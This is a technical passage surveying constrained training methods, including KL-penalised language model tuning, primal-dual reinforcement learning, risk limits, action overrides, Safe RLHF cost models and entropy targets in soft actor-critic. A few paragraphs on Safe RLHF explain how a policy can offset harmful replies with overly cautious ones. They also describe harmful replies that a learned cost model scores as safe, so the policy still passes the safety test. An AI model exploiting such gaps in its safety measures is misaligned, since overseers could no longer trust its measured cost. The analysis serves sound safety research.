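The last term is the divergence due to breaking the rule, and the other is the distortion among the texts that obey it. In the positive-sentiment task, rule-breaking accounts for only 0.02 of the KL-penalised policy's 5.70 nats, so nearly all of the divergence is distortion. Khalifa and colleagues had seen the same problem in a similar task, where two sentences made up 80% of a KL-penalised policy's 10,000 samples. Distribution matching causes less distortion, about 1.16 nats, but it breaks the rule 40% of the time. Its total of 1.67 nats is only slightly below the 1.77 that the identity gives for the untrained model, 17% of whose texts are positive.

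That last figure differs from the 2.06 in the table because the table's values are noisy estimates. The table lists a divergence of zero for a policy that mentions WikiLeaks in 68% of its texts, but its true divergence is at least 0.39 nats.

The distortion is surprising, because the exact optimum under a KL penalty keeps texts with equal reward in their original proportions. The training settings, which include a target divergence of 6 nats from the original model, suggest an explanation. All six KL-penalised runs ended between 5.88 and 6.03 nats. A policy that always writes positive texts needs to move only 1.77 nats, and no value of the penalty coefficient β takes the exact optimum further than that. A procedure that adjusts β to reach 6 nats would therefore push β towards zero, leaving nothing to keep the texts varied. The WikiLeaks task fits this explanation, since always mentioning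 WikiLeaks takes about 9 nats, which is more than the target. If this is right, the comparison reflects how these runs set the penalty more than it reflects KL penalties in general.

Korbak and colleagues also point to a companion paper that interprets KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference. The original model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior that training approximates. If tilting raises an agent's deferral rate from 20% to 50%, the odds of deferring increase by a factor of 4, which is the likelihood ratio. Halving β squares this ratio to 16, which is equivalent to updating on the same evidence twice, and raises the posterior probability of deferring to 80%.

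On the Bayesian reading, the penalty is part of what defines the target, because without a prior the target shrinks to the highest-reward outputs. The reading works best for strict rules, since requiring a feature in every text amounts to conditioning the original model on that feature, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. With graded rewards, β sets the strength of the evidence, and no observation determines β. A requirement on the whole distribution, such as that half of all biographies be about women, isn't evidence about any single biography. The Bayesian formula correctly describes the target of KL-penalised training, but the choice of that target still needs to be justified.

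### Enforcing the constraint when the model generates

Developers can also correct a policy's errors each time it generates a text. If every text must have some feature, the simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws texts from the original model and discards those without the feature. The remaining texts follow the target distribution exactly, but rarer features require more draws. For the word "Wikileaks", each accepted text takes roughly 10,000. GUARD, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, instead draws from a model already trained towards the target. In the "amazing" task, 69% of that model's texts have the feature, so each accepted text takes about 1.45 draws. Every accepted text has the feature, but most of the distortion remains, because discarding the failures in that task would remove only 0.37 of the 2.10 nats.

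Checking texts one at a time can't produce a required share of one half, because a biography of a man is acceptable on its own. Eikema and colleagues handle this case with quasi-rejection sampling. It compares each text's importance weight with a chosen ceiling, always accepts texts above the ceiling, and accepts any other text with a probability equal to its weight divided by the ceiling. Raising the ceiling gives a closer match and more discarded texts. The total variation distance from the target (the largest difference in the probability of any set of texts) is at most the target's probability of a text above the ceiling. They applied the method to a policy that Khalifa and colleagues had trained to write only about scientists, half of them women:

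| Source of texts | Accepted | Scientists | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained policy | All | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| Trained policy | 1 in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Trained policy | 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

Texts about women scientists made up 19.6% of the trained policy's output. If wrong proportions had been the policy's only fault, keeping all of those texts and an equal number about other scientists, 39% of the output in total, would have fully corrected it. The correction actually required rejecting far more texts, which shows that the policy had also distorted the texts within each group.

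At an acceptance rate of one in 1,000, sampling from the trained policy was less efficient than filtering the original model's texts. Texts about women scientists make up 0.14% of the original model's output, so keeping all of them and an equal number about other scientists would give exact samples from the target at a rate of about one in 360. The trained policy is useful to someone who can accept an approximate match at a rate of one in 10.

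A strict prohibition needs enforcement outside training, because a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Its output layer is a softmax, which takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so a token that scores 20 below another is about 500 million times less probable but still possible. Kim and colleagues point out that this limitation applies to every method that relies on fine-tuning alone, including PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and DPO, which trains directly on people's preferences between pairs of outputs.

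Blocking a forbidden token at every step gives it zero probability but distorts the rest of the distribution. Suppose a model starts half of its replies with "A" and half with "B", and 90% of the A replies contain a forbidden word, while no B replies do. Discarding the forbidden replies reduces A's share to 9% of those that remain, but blocking the word leaves it at 50%, because the block takes effect only after the reply has begun. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes a probabilistic alternative, GEN-C, which guarantees that outputs follow rules that developers can write as logical constraints, and reports perfect accuracy on Sudoku puzzles.

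These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the check. The rule for identifying women counts pronouns, so it misses a biography of a woman that contains no pronouns. Developers would also have to check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, because discarding a draft wastes only computation, but an agent can't discard a refund it has already paid.

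## Limits on expected cost in constrained reinforcement learning

Developers of agents that drive cars or run heating systems often limit the average cost of the agent's actions rather than specify how often it should take each one. During training, pursuing reward creates pressure to exceed that limit, and a learned penalty on cost has to balance the two.

### The problem and the training loop

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. If V_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, V_c(π) its expected total cost and b the limit, the problem is to

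maximise V_r(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ b.

The cost totals usually discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of the same cost now, so training controls a slightly different total from the one an observer would count. With a cost limit, the optimal policy may also have to randomise, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't.

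The usual method gives cost a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b).

For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step pays its reward minus λ times its cost. Primal-dual training repeats three operations:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost.
2. Raise λ in proportion to the excess over the limit, or lower it in proportion to the slack, stopping at zero.
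3. Update the policy to earn more reward minus λ times cost.

In the derivation of the target distribution, λ came from solving an equation. Here the learner has to find λ by trial and error while the policy is also changing.

### Why the right price can give the wrong policy

For any λ, the highest achievable L is at least as large as the best reward within the limit, because the second term does not lower L for a policy that respects the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain and colleagues proved that the lowest bound equals the best reward within the limit, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limit. This holds even though the problem is not concave in the policy's probabilities, because the achievable pairs of expected reward and expected cost form a convex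 set. The set is convex because an agent can toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, restate the result along with an upper bound on the optimal multiplier λ. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/(ζ(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor and ζ is the margin by which the most compliant policy stays within the limit. The bound goes to infinity as ζ shrinks to zero.

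The theorem equates two numbers. It doesn't promise that a policy which maximises L at the right price will respect the limit, and a very small example is enough to see why. An agent makes one decision. The fast action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the slow action has neither, and the limit on average cost is 0.3. If the agent acts fast with probability p, then

L = p − λ(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ.

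When λ is below 1, the policy that maximizes L always acts fast, and L is 1 − 0.7λ. When λ is above 1, the policy that maximizes L always acts slowly, and L is 0.3λ. The bound is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.3. This is also the best reward within the limit, so the duality gap is zero. But at λ = 1, L does not depend on p, so every policy maximizes L, including the one that always acts fast and incurs more than three times the permitted cost.

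Suppose the learner starts at λ = 0, adjusts λ by 0.1 times the violation and finds the best policy in every round. It acts fast for fifteen rounds while λ rises by 0.07 a round to 1.05. Then it switches to slow, λ falls by 0.03 a round, and the learner soon switches back. From then on it acts fast in about three rounds out of ten, although no single round's policy acts fast with a probability near 0.3.

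The average cost over all rounds does approach the limit. Because λ accumulates past violations, this average after T rounds is 0.3 + 10λ/T, or about 0.40 after 100 rounds and 0.31 after 1,000. Most guarantees for primal-dual methods cover this average. They apply to a mixture policy, which stores the policy from every round and runs one at random. Lu and colleagues object that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that the one picked may violate the limit badly. Practitioners therefore deploy the final policy, which the guarantees don't cover.

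*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021) gives a related example in which no fixed weighting of the rewards produces the required policy. The paper's remedy is to include the multiplier in the state that the policy observes and to keep updating it after training. In the fast-and-slow example, the agent would then keep switching during use, and its own running average would settle at 0.3. This works for a limit on energy use over a month but much less well for a limit on risk to each customer, because some customers would still encounter the fast policy.

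Entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for spreading its probability, can remove the tie. With a bonus of weight α, the best probability of acting fast becomes 1/(1 + e^((λ−1)/α)), which changes smoothly with the price:

| Multiplier λ | Best p, no bonus | Best p, α = 0.1 | Best p, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0085 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1.085 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
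| 1.2 | 0 | 0.12 | almost 0 |

With α = 0.1, a multiplier of 1.085 gives the required 0.3, and no other policy does as well with that multiplier. But the bonus has to be large enough relative to how fast λ is updated. Near the solution, each round multiplies the error in λ by 1 − 0.1 × 0.21/α. With α = 0.1, this factor is 0.79 and the error shrinks toward zero. With α = 0.01, it is −1.1, so the error changes sign and grows each round, and the swings return.

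Lu and colleagues use a different remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation. With a penalty weight of 10, the best policy in the example is p = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/10 for λ between 0 and 1. Under their update rule, λ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, and p goes from 0.4 to 0.35 to 0.325, so the violation halves every round. They prove that the final policy itself comes within any chosen tolerance of the optimum and of the limit. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state, and policies that are log-linear in a set of sufficiently expressive features. It doesn't cover neural networks, and its bound on computation is loose, since halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 64.

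### Measured violations of final policies

Lu and colleagues then trained neural networks on three simulated robots that earn reward for moving quickly and incur cost for exceeding a speed limit. The limit on cost per episode was 25. The figures below are the final policies' costs minus this limit, so negative numbers mean compliance. Each cell gives the mean, the 95th percentile and the worst case.

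| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned multiplier | −5.0 / −2.4 / −2.3 | −7.7 / −3.4 / −3.2 | −6.6 / 5.7 / 7.7 |
| CPO, which constrains each update | −11.3 / −5.0 / −4.0 | 6.2 / 55.1 / 68.6 | 3.9 / 39.6 / 50.1 |
| PPO with the augmented Lagrangian | 2.4 / 12.2 / 12.7 | −7.1 / −4.0 / −3.8 | −9.9 / −3.9 / −2.9 |
| SPMA with the augmented Lagrangian | −2.7 / 5.8 / 7.2 | −0.7 / 1.8 / 1.9 | −6.1 / −3.0 / −2.7 |

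The experiment covered five trained networks per method, with ten episodes for each final policy. The percentiles are consistent with interpolation between five values, so the "worst case" appears to be the average of the worst training run, and single episodes may have gone higher. On the half-cheetah, one CPO run exceeded the limit by 68.6, while the other four averaged 9.4 below it. A developer who trained once would probably have gotten a compliant policy, but could have gotten one whose average cost was almost four times the limit.

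PPO with an ordinary multiplier had a lower mean cost and a lower worst case than SPMA with the augmented Lagrangian on two of the three robots, and its worst run exceeded the limit only on the hopper. These results don't really support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that SPMA with the augmented Lagrangian satisfies the constraints most consistently. The augmented method has a theoretical advantage, but in these tests a well-tuned ordinary multiplier did about as well. For every method except CPO, they searched over settings and kept the policy with the highest return among those that roughly met the limit, so the table gives a favourable estimate of how often a first attempt would comply. CPO ran with fixed settings, which may account for some of its bad runs.

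Training fails differently when no policy can meet the limit. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to run a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels. The agent sets the compressor every 15 minutes and is trained to use little energy while keeping the temperature inside a comfort band. The cost is the number of degrees outside the band, and the limit was zero. Every policy has some cost because an episode can start outside the band and the house has no cooling, so the multiplier could only rise. It ended at its programmed ceiling of 100 in all ten training runs.

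The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods. One kelvin-hour of discomfort is one degree outside the band for one hour. SAC and DDPG are standard algorithms for continuous actions.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| SAC, fixed price of 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, learned multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| SAC, fixed price of 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
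| DDPG, fixed price of 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, learned multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| DDPG, fixed price of 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

The comfort requirement clearly binds, because when the penalty on discomfort is low enough, the best policy is never to heat the house, which results in 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort. But the policies don't satisfy the requirement, and its stated limit no longer affects them, since any limit below the lowest achievable discomfort would have driven the multiplier to the same ceiling. The effective specification was that ceiling of 100, which an engineer had set as a precaution.

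The learned multipliers led to more discomfort than a multiplier fixed at 100, which is a little odd because they also ended at 100. The search for training settings probably explains part of this. For the learned multipliers, it favoured low energy use among settings that caused less discomfort than the conventional controller, which was easy to achieve. Raising the limit above the unavoidable level of discomfort would let the multiplier settle, but as Liebeskind and colleagues note, limiting total discomfort is different from requiring comfort at every step. Developers can record the multiplier without extra work, and a multiplier that stays at its ceiling is a reliable warning that the limit is not being met.

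### Rare, severe violations

A limit on average cost allows a few very costly episodes, and training often has a reason to seek them out. Suppose that a delivery robot can drive in three ways, with a limit of 25 on average cost:

| Driving | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Steady | 14 | 25 |
| Reckless | 30 | 100 |

Steady driving incurs exactly the cost limit and earns a reward of 14. Driving recklessly in one episode out of four, at four times the limit, and carefully in the rest has the same average cost but earns 15, so it is the optimal policy. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) describes this as a general property of constrained Markov decision processes, whose optimal solutions can mix infrequent catastrophes with frequent excessive caution.

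One proposal is to constrain a function of each episode's total cost, such as the excess over the budget, which is 75 for a reckless episode and zero for the others. The mixture then has an expected excess of 18.75, so a limit near zero rules it out, and the robot drives steadily and earns one unit less reward. Another common choice is conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. For the mixture, the average over the worst 10% is 100.

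Limits of this kind make the policy's task harder because the right action depends on the past. An agent that has incurred 24 of its 25 permitted units of cost should be more careful than one that has incurred none. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore give the policy the reward and cost accumulated so far, along with the cost limit. In a navigation task with a simulated car, they compared their method with a version that limits only the average cost. That version kept its mean cost just below the limit but often exceeded the limit within an episode, sometimes reaching more than double. The version that penalised the excess brought the expected excess close to zero and lost relatively little reward.

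Because the budget is an input, they could also change it without retraining. In tests with five training runs and 1,000 episodes each, reward rose with the budget. This is rare direct evidence of how reward responds to the budget, and it suggests that the constraint was binding over the range they tried. The method needs a small positive tolerance on the expected excess. Without one, the multiplier could only rise, as it did in the heating experiment.

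A policy can also meet a limit on average while violating it in particular situations. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) impose a limit at every state. Each state then needs its own penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier), so a second neural network learns these weights.

Such networks are even less stable than a single multiplier. When training raises the multiplier in a dangerous state, the network also raises it in safe states nearby. Once the policy avoids the danger, the training data no longer includes examples of it, and the network may lose the value it had learned there. Zhang and colleagues add a squared penalty and train the multiplier network towards an explicitly computed target. In eight simulated tasks with five runs each, their learning curves oscillate much less than those of earlier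 multiplier networks, and they report the best overall balance of cost and reward.

Their strict rule allowed no future unsafe states, but to avoid excessive caution they relaxed it to allow an expected discounted total of up to 0.1 unsafe steps. With their discount factor of 0.99, this limit permits a violation that is certain to occur 230 steps ahead, because it adds just under 0.1 to the total. It also permits a 10% chance of a single violation at the next step. The convergence proof also assumes that cost is convex in the policy and that the networks fit their targets exactly, which deep networks don't guarantee.

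### Overriding actions

A check on each action does not depend on the multiplier. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-dimensional quadrotor. The agent chooses both a control action and how long to hold it, and receives more reward for acting less often. Before an action takes effect, a simple model predicts the next state. If the predicted tilt is too large, a conventional controller takes over for the shortest permitted interval.

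They compared this with a learner that had no override and instead received a learned penalty whenever the same prediction came out unsafe. At its best checkpoint, the penalized learner's rate of hard violations reached 35.4% on the quadrotor, and its average interval between actions was 21% to 52% shorter across the three tasks. The final networks were worse, at 59.4% on the quadrotor. On the pendulum the rate was 43.5%, with a standard deviation of 48.6 points over three training runs, which means that some runs almost complied and others violated nearly all the time.

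The system with the override had no hard violations because the override replaces every action that would count as one. A fairer comparison would add the override to the penalized learner after training. The choice of learning algorithm also seems to matter a great deal. On a three-dimensional quadrotor, Haroon and colleagues replaced DQN with SAC, which includes an entropy bonus. The penalized learner then had no hard violations and held its actions for about 0.31 seconds on average, compared with 0.30 seconds for the agent trained with the override. They credit the entropy bonus with keeping the policy away from the boundary, but this remains a guess because the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

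An override constrains what the system does but may leave the policy unconstrained. Suppose the network in the fast-and-slow example acts fast half the time and a check blocks two fifths of those attempts. The system then acts fast 30% of the time, but the network's probability of acting fast is still 0.5, and the system would act fast half the time again if someone switched the check off. The override also depends on accurate prediction. Haroon and colleagues prove that their backup controller moves the system towards balance, but only for a linear approximation of the physics, and the proof doesn't extend to the three-dimensional quadrotor at the interval they chose.

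### Inferring costs from demonstrations

People can sometimes show acceptable behaviour more easily than they can write down a cost. If drivers regularly take a longer route although a shortcut would earn more reward, the shortcut probably has a cost that the reward function leaves out. Constraint inference estimates the cost that best explains such choices.

To judge how well a cost explains a choice, the method needs a model of how demonstrators choose. Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, picks the most random policy consistent with the observed averages. "Causal" means each action may depend on what has already happened but not on later chance events, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a demonstrator can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 2 or −2 with equal probability. Weighting each sequence of events by its probability times e^reward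 makes the gamble 79% likely to be chosen, as though the demonstrator could influence its outcome. The causal version uses the gamble's expected reward, which is 0, and so makes the two options equally likely.

In the fast-and-slow example, the multiplier on the cost can also be inferred from demonstrations. When demonstrators act fast 30% of the time, the inferred multiplier is 1.085 if they weight entropy at 0.1 and 1.169 if they weight it at 0.2. The demonstrations alone are not enough to determine which is right, or to distinguish a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 1.085 from a cost of 2 with half that multiplier. The inferred multiplier also doesn't carry over to a different kind of learner. An agent trained with a multiplier of 1.085 and no entropy bonus never acts fast.

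Missing behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose that, under a model with no constraints, an action has a 12% chance of appearing in each demonstration. The chance that it appears in none of 20 demonstrations is about 8%. Forbidding the action raises the probability of its absence to 100%, so maximising likelihood alone always favours forbidding whatever is missing from the demonstrations. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, starting with the one that raises the likelihood most. They tested the method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. In 2021, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry used causal entropy to extend the method to uncertain outcomes.

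Baert and colleagues went on to train policies this way in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They learn the cost and the policy together, then measure the reward and the number of constraint violations. They also test whether the learned cost works for other agents, and they report better results than earlier methods. Experimenters can count violations in simulations like these because they know the true constraint and hide it from the learner. When people infer a constraint because nobody can write it down, they can't count violations this way and can only check whether the policy resembles the demonstrations.

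### Language models with a separate cost model

Developers of language models have adopted the same formulation, with a cost learned from people's judgments. The best-known early example is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Annotators compared replies separately for helpfulness and for harm. One network learned a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learned a cost from the harm comparisons. The cost network also learned to give harmful replies a positive cost and safe ones a negative one. Primal-dual training then raised the average reward while a multiplier held the average cost below a limit. Over three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful replies to the paper's evaluation prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%.

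That was a large improvement, although about one reply in forty was still harmful. The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts and replies, so negative costs can cancel positive ones. If 90 prompts have an average cost of −2 and another ten average 10, the overall average is −0.8. The model meets a limit of zero while giving harmful answers to a tenth of the prompts. It could lower the average further by making its harmless answers more cautious.

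Peng, Guo and colleagues use the term "safety compensation" for extra safety on one prompt offsetting harm on another in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, first released in 2024. Their method prevents this by penalising the violation on each prompt. Even a limit on each prompt can allow some harmful replies if it applies to the average cost over replies. For example, if 95% of replies to a prompt have a cost of −1 and the other 5% have a cost of 15, the average is −0.2, which satisfies a limit of zero.

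A single multiplier λ makes the problem worse because it gives cost the same weight on every prompt. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy is the original model with each reply's probability multiplied by exp((reward − λ·cost)/β), then normalized. Suppose β = 1 and λ = 1, and for one prompt a harmful reply scores 3 higher on reward than the safe reply and 2 higher on cost. Training then multiplies the odds of the harmful reply over the safe one by e, or about 2.7. λ would have to be at least 1.5 to keep those odds from rising. Even if λ is exactly right for the average over all prompts, it can make the model more harmful on this one.

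Chittepu and colleagues address sampling error in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). They train against a pessimistic version of the limit, then run a statistical test on the result before accepting it. They prove that the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is no higher than a chosen value, and they tried the procedure on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. This is a stronger guarantee than a training curve gives. But the limit still applies to average cost, and the costs still come from a learned model. If a policy produces harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe, the measured cost stays low, the multiplier doesn't rise and the policy passes the test.

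## Entropy bonuses and entropy targets

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for spreading its probability over several actions as well as for doing its task. Developers can fix the weight of this entropy bonus in advance, or they can set a target entropy and let training adjust the weight until the policy reaches it. The adjusted weight is a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the policy's entropy from falling too low, like the multipliers used to limit cost.

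### The soft-optimal policy

The objective adds an entropy term to the reward at every step:

maximise the expected sum of r(s, a) + αH(π(·|s)).

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and the temperature α is the amount of reward that one nat of entropy is worth. For a single decision, this is the KL-penalised problem with a uniform reference, so the solution is again an exponential tilt:

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s).

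This is the soft-optimal policy. Q(s,a) is the reward for action a plus, in a task with several decisions, the later rewards and entropy bonuses that the agent can expect after taking a. The value of situation s is α ln Z(s), which is higher when the agent has many acceptable actions.

Suppose that approving a claim earns 1.0 and deferring earns 0.9:

| Temperature α | Probability of deferring | Entropy (nats) |
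|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.692 |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

The agent's policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. If the developers keep α at 0.1 but rescale the rewards to 10 and 9, the share of claims on which the agent defers falls from 27% to about one in 22,000. A bonus with a fixed weight therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of entropy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that as an agent improves, the size of the rewards it collects changes, so entropy can vary unpredictably even within one training run.

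### Adjusting the temperature to reach a target

Their algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), deals with this by stating the entropy and leaving the temperature free. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average entropy is at least a target H̄. One network, the critic, estimates Q, and another, the actor, learns a policy close to the soft-optimal one. The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier, and training updates it along with the networks:

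1. Sample actions from the current policy and average −ln π(a|s), which estimates its entropy.
2. Subtract the target H̄ from this estimate.
3. Lower α in proportion to any surplus, or raise it in proportion to any shortfall.

If the target in the example is 0.5 nats, the temperature settles at 0.072 and the agent defers on 20% of claims. If the developers multiply the rewards by ten, the temperature settles at 0.72 and the agent still defers on 20%. This is an advantage over a fixed bonus, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern versions of SAC usually tune the temperature this way.

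The target applies to the policy's average entropy over the situations the agent visits. Haarnoja and colleagues chose an average so that the policy could be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where several are about equally good. Their derivation assumes that training finds the exact optimum at each stage. The approximate version relies on convexity assumptions that neural networks don't meet, but the researchers found that it worked in practice.

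Most SAC tasks have continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, so the policy's entropy can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. The usual target is −1 nat per action dimension, the entropy of an action spread evenly over about 18% of its permitted range.

### Whether the measured entropy reaches the target

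Haarnoja and colleagues judged SAC by the rewards it earned. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, Kobayashi (2023) tracked the policy's entropy during training on three simulated robots in each of two simulators, with 24 training runs per task. The entropy stayed close to the target in all six tasks. These policies matched their target much more closely than the models in the language-model experiments matched their required proportions.

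Kobayashi considers it a fault that the entropy stays at the target, since the target is supposed to be a lower bound and people expect a maximum-entropy method to exceed it when it can. But SAC's constrained problem does not reward entropy above the target, and the best policy without the constraint is deterministic, so a binding constraint should hold the entropy at the limit. Haarnoja and colleagues had said they expected this. The complaint is therefore about the formulation, which requires a minimum amount of entropy but does not maximize it.

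The match is weaker outside the training conditions. Kobayashi also trained a real robot arm to adjust six stiffness and damping settings while its tip followed a moving point. Six action dimensions imply a target of −6 nats, and on new paths the trained policies averaged −5.61. The average fell to −7.34 when the arm held a weight of about half a kilogram, and to −7.38 when a person moved the arm by hand. Each drop is equivalent to narrowing the spread in each action dimension by about a quarter. The temperature acts only during training, so nothing corrected the policies when their entropy fell in unfamiliar conditions.

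Sometimes people remove the randomness altogether. In their benchmark tests, Haarnoja and colleagues had SAC take its mean action at each step instead of sampling one. A developer who deploys a policy this way has used the entropy target to improve learning, but the target doesn't constrain the deployed policy's actions.

### What entropy regularisation has achieved

Entropy maximisation has worked well as an aid to learning. On the simulated benchmarks, SAC performed about as well as the other algorithms on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones, and the automatic temperature worked in every environment without separate tuning. Haarnoja and colleagues also trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real-world experience. Although it had trained only on flat ground, the robot could then walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps. They credit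 entropy maximisation for this, but they did not train a comparison robot without it. Theorems on the robustness of maximum-entropy policies give their explanation some support.

Kobayashi tested whether more random policies cope better with interference by letting SAC's entropy rise above the minimum by an amount that another network learned for each situation. When a fraction of the simulated robots' actions were replaced with random ones, the more random policies generally kept more of their reward. Without this interference, they sometimes did worse than ordinary SAC. When a person moved a real robot arm, the average return was 19.5 with the extra entropy and 6.6 without it, but returns varied so much between trials that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

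### Equal entropy, different behaviour

Entropy depends only on the list of probabilities and ignores which action each one belongs to. Suppose a customer has a valid claim, and the refund agent can approve it with a short message, approve it with a long message or reject it:

| Policy | Approve, short message | Approve, long message | Reject | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies the wording | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
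| Varies the decision | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

An entropy target cannot distinguish these policies, although the second wrongly rejects half of all valid claims, so the reward has to distinguish them. If the reward is accurate, the soft-optimal policy puts most of its randomness into the wording, where variety doesn't reduce the reward.

An entropy target that is too high causes wrong rejections even when the reward is accurate. Choosing between two good actions gives at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of entropy, so a target of 0.9 on claims like this one forces the agent to reject at least 7% of them, however large the penalty. Kobayashi notes that a version of SAC for discrete actions sets its target at 98% of the maximum entropy. With these three actions, that target would force the agent to reject 24% of valid claims. Averaging entropy over situations helps only if the agent meets other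 situations where acting randomly loses less reward. A developer who wants variety without wrong rejections needs a separate constraint on rejections, or a reference policy that seldom makes them.

### Tasks that need precise control

The soft-optimal policy also depends on the entropy available later, so it can favor an action that leads to a bad state because the agent can act randomly there. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a two-step example. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. The agent then picks a second number. In the good state, the reward is 1 if that number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, the reward is always −1.

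The best plan is obvious and earns 1, but it requires a precise second action, whose entropy is at most ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats. The bad state allows a uniform choice with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At the example's temperature of 1, this difference of 2.30 nats outweighs the two units of reward that the agent gives up by choosing the bad state. Below a temperature of about 0.87, the agent prefers the best plan.

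SAC learned to enter the bad state almost every time, while PPO, which had no entropy bonus, learned the right plan. The exact soft-optimal policy would enter the bad state only 57% of the time, because the soft values of the two halves are −0.603 and −0.304. The rest of SAC's failure probably comes from approximation, including its use of a single bell-shaped distribution for each action.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states to any task with continuous actions can make the soft-optimal policy at a chosen point follow any distribution, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. The theorem shows that the damage has no general limit, but the proof relies on states designed to cause it and doesn't show how often real tasks contain such states.

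Their experiments suggest that some do. Across five training runs per task, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including one where the agent has to go around a wall and PPO got stuck in front of it. SAC could fly the quadrotor when the physics was simplified. Adjusting the temperature automatically helped in some of the difficult tasks but never brought SAC up to PPO's level.

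SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so comparing them wouldn't by itself show that entropy was responsible. Better evidence comes from a modified SAC that also learned values without the entropy bonus and used them wherever the two sets of values disagreed sharply. This change largely corrected its behaviour with the vehicle and the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues offer the modified SAC as a diagnostic, because checking for such disagreement at every state is impractical in large problems.

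### Entropy in place of a reference policy

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the reward is a proxy for those preferences, and the KL penalty keeps the model near text that the reward model can judge. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace this penalty. They trained models of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise posts, and used another language model to measure how often the results beat reference summaries.

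At the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty, the smaller model over-optimised at every entropy weight tested, gaining proxy reward at the expense of summary quality. At a tenth of that rate, the well-behaved runs won 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before training. But a run with no entropy bonus also won about 50%, so the bonus can't account for most of the gain. None of the larger models improved on their starting point, even at a twentieth of the rate that worked with a KL penalty.

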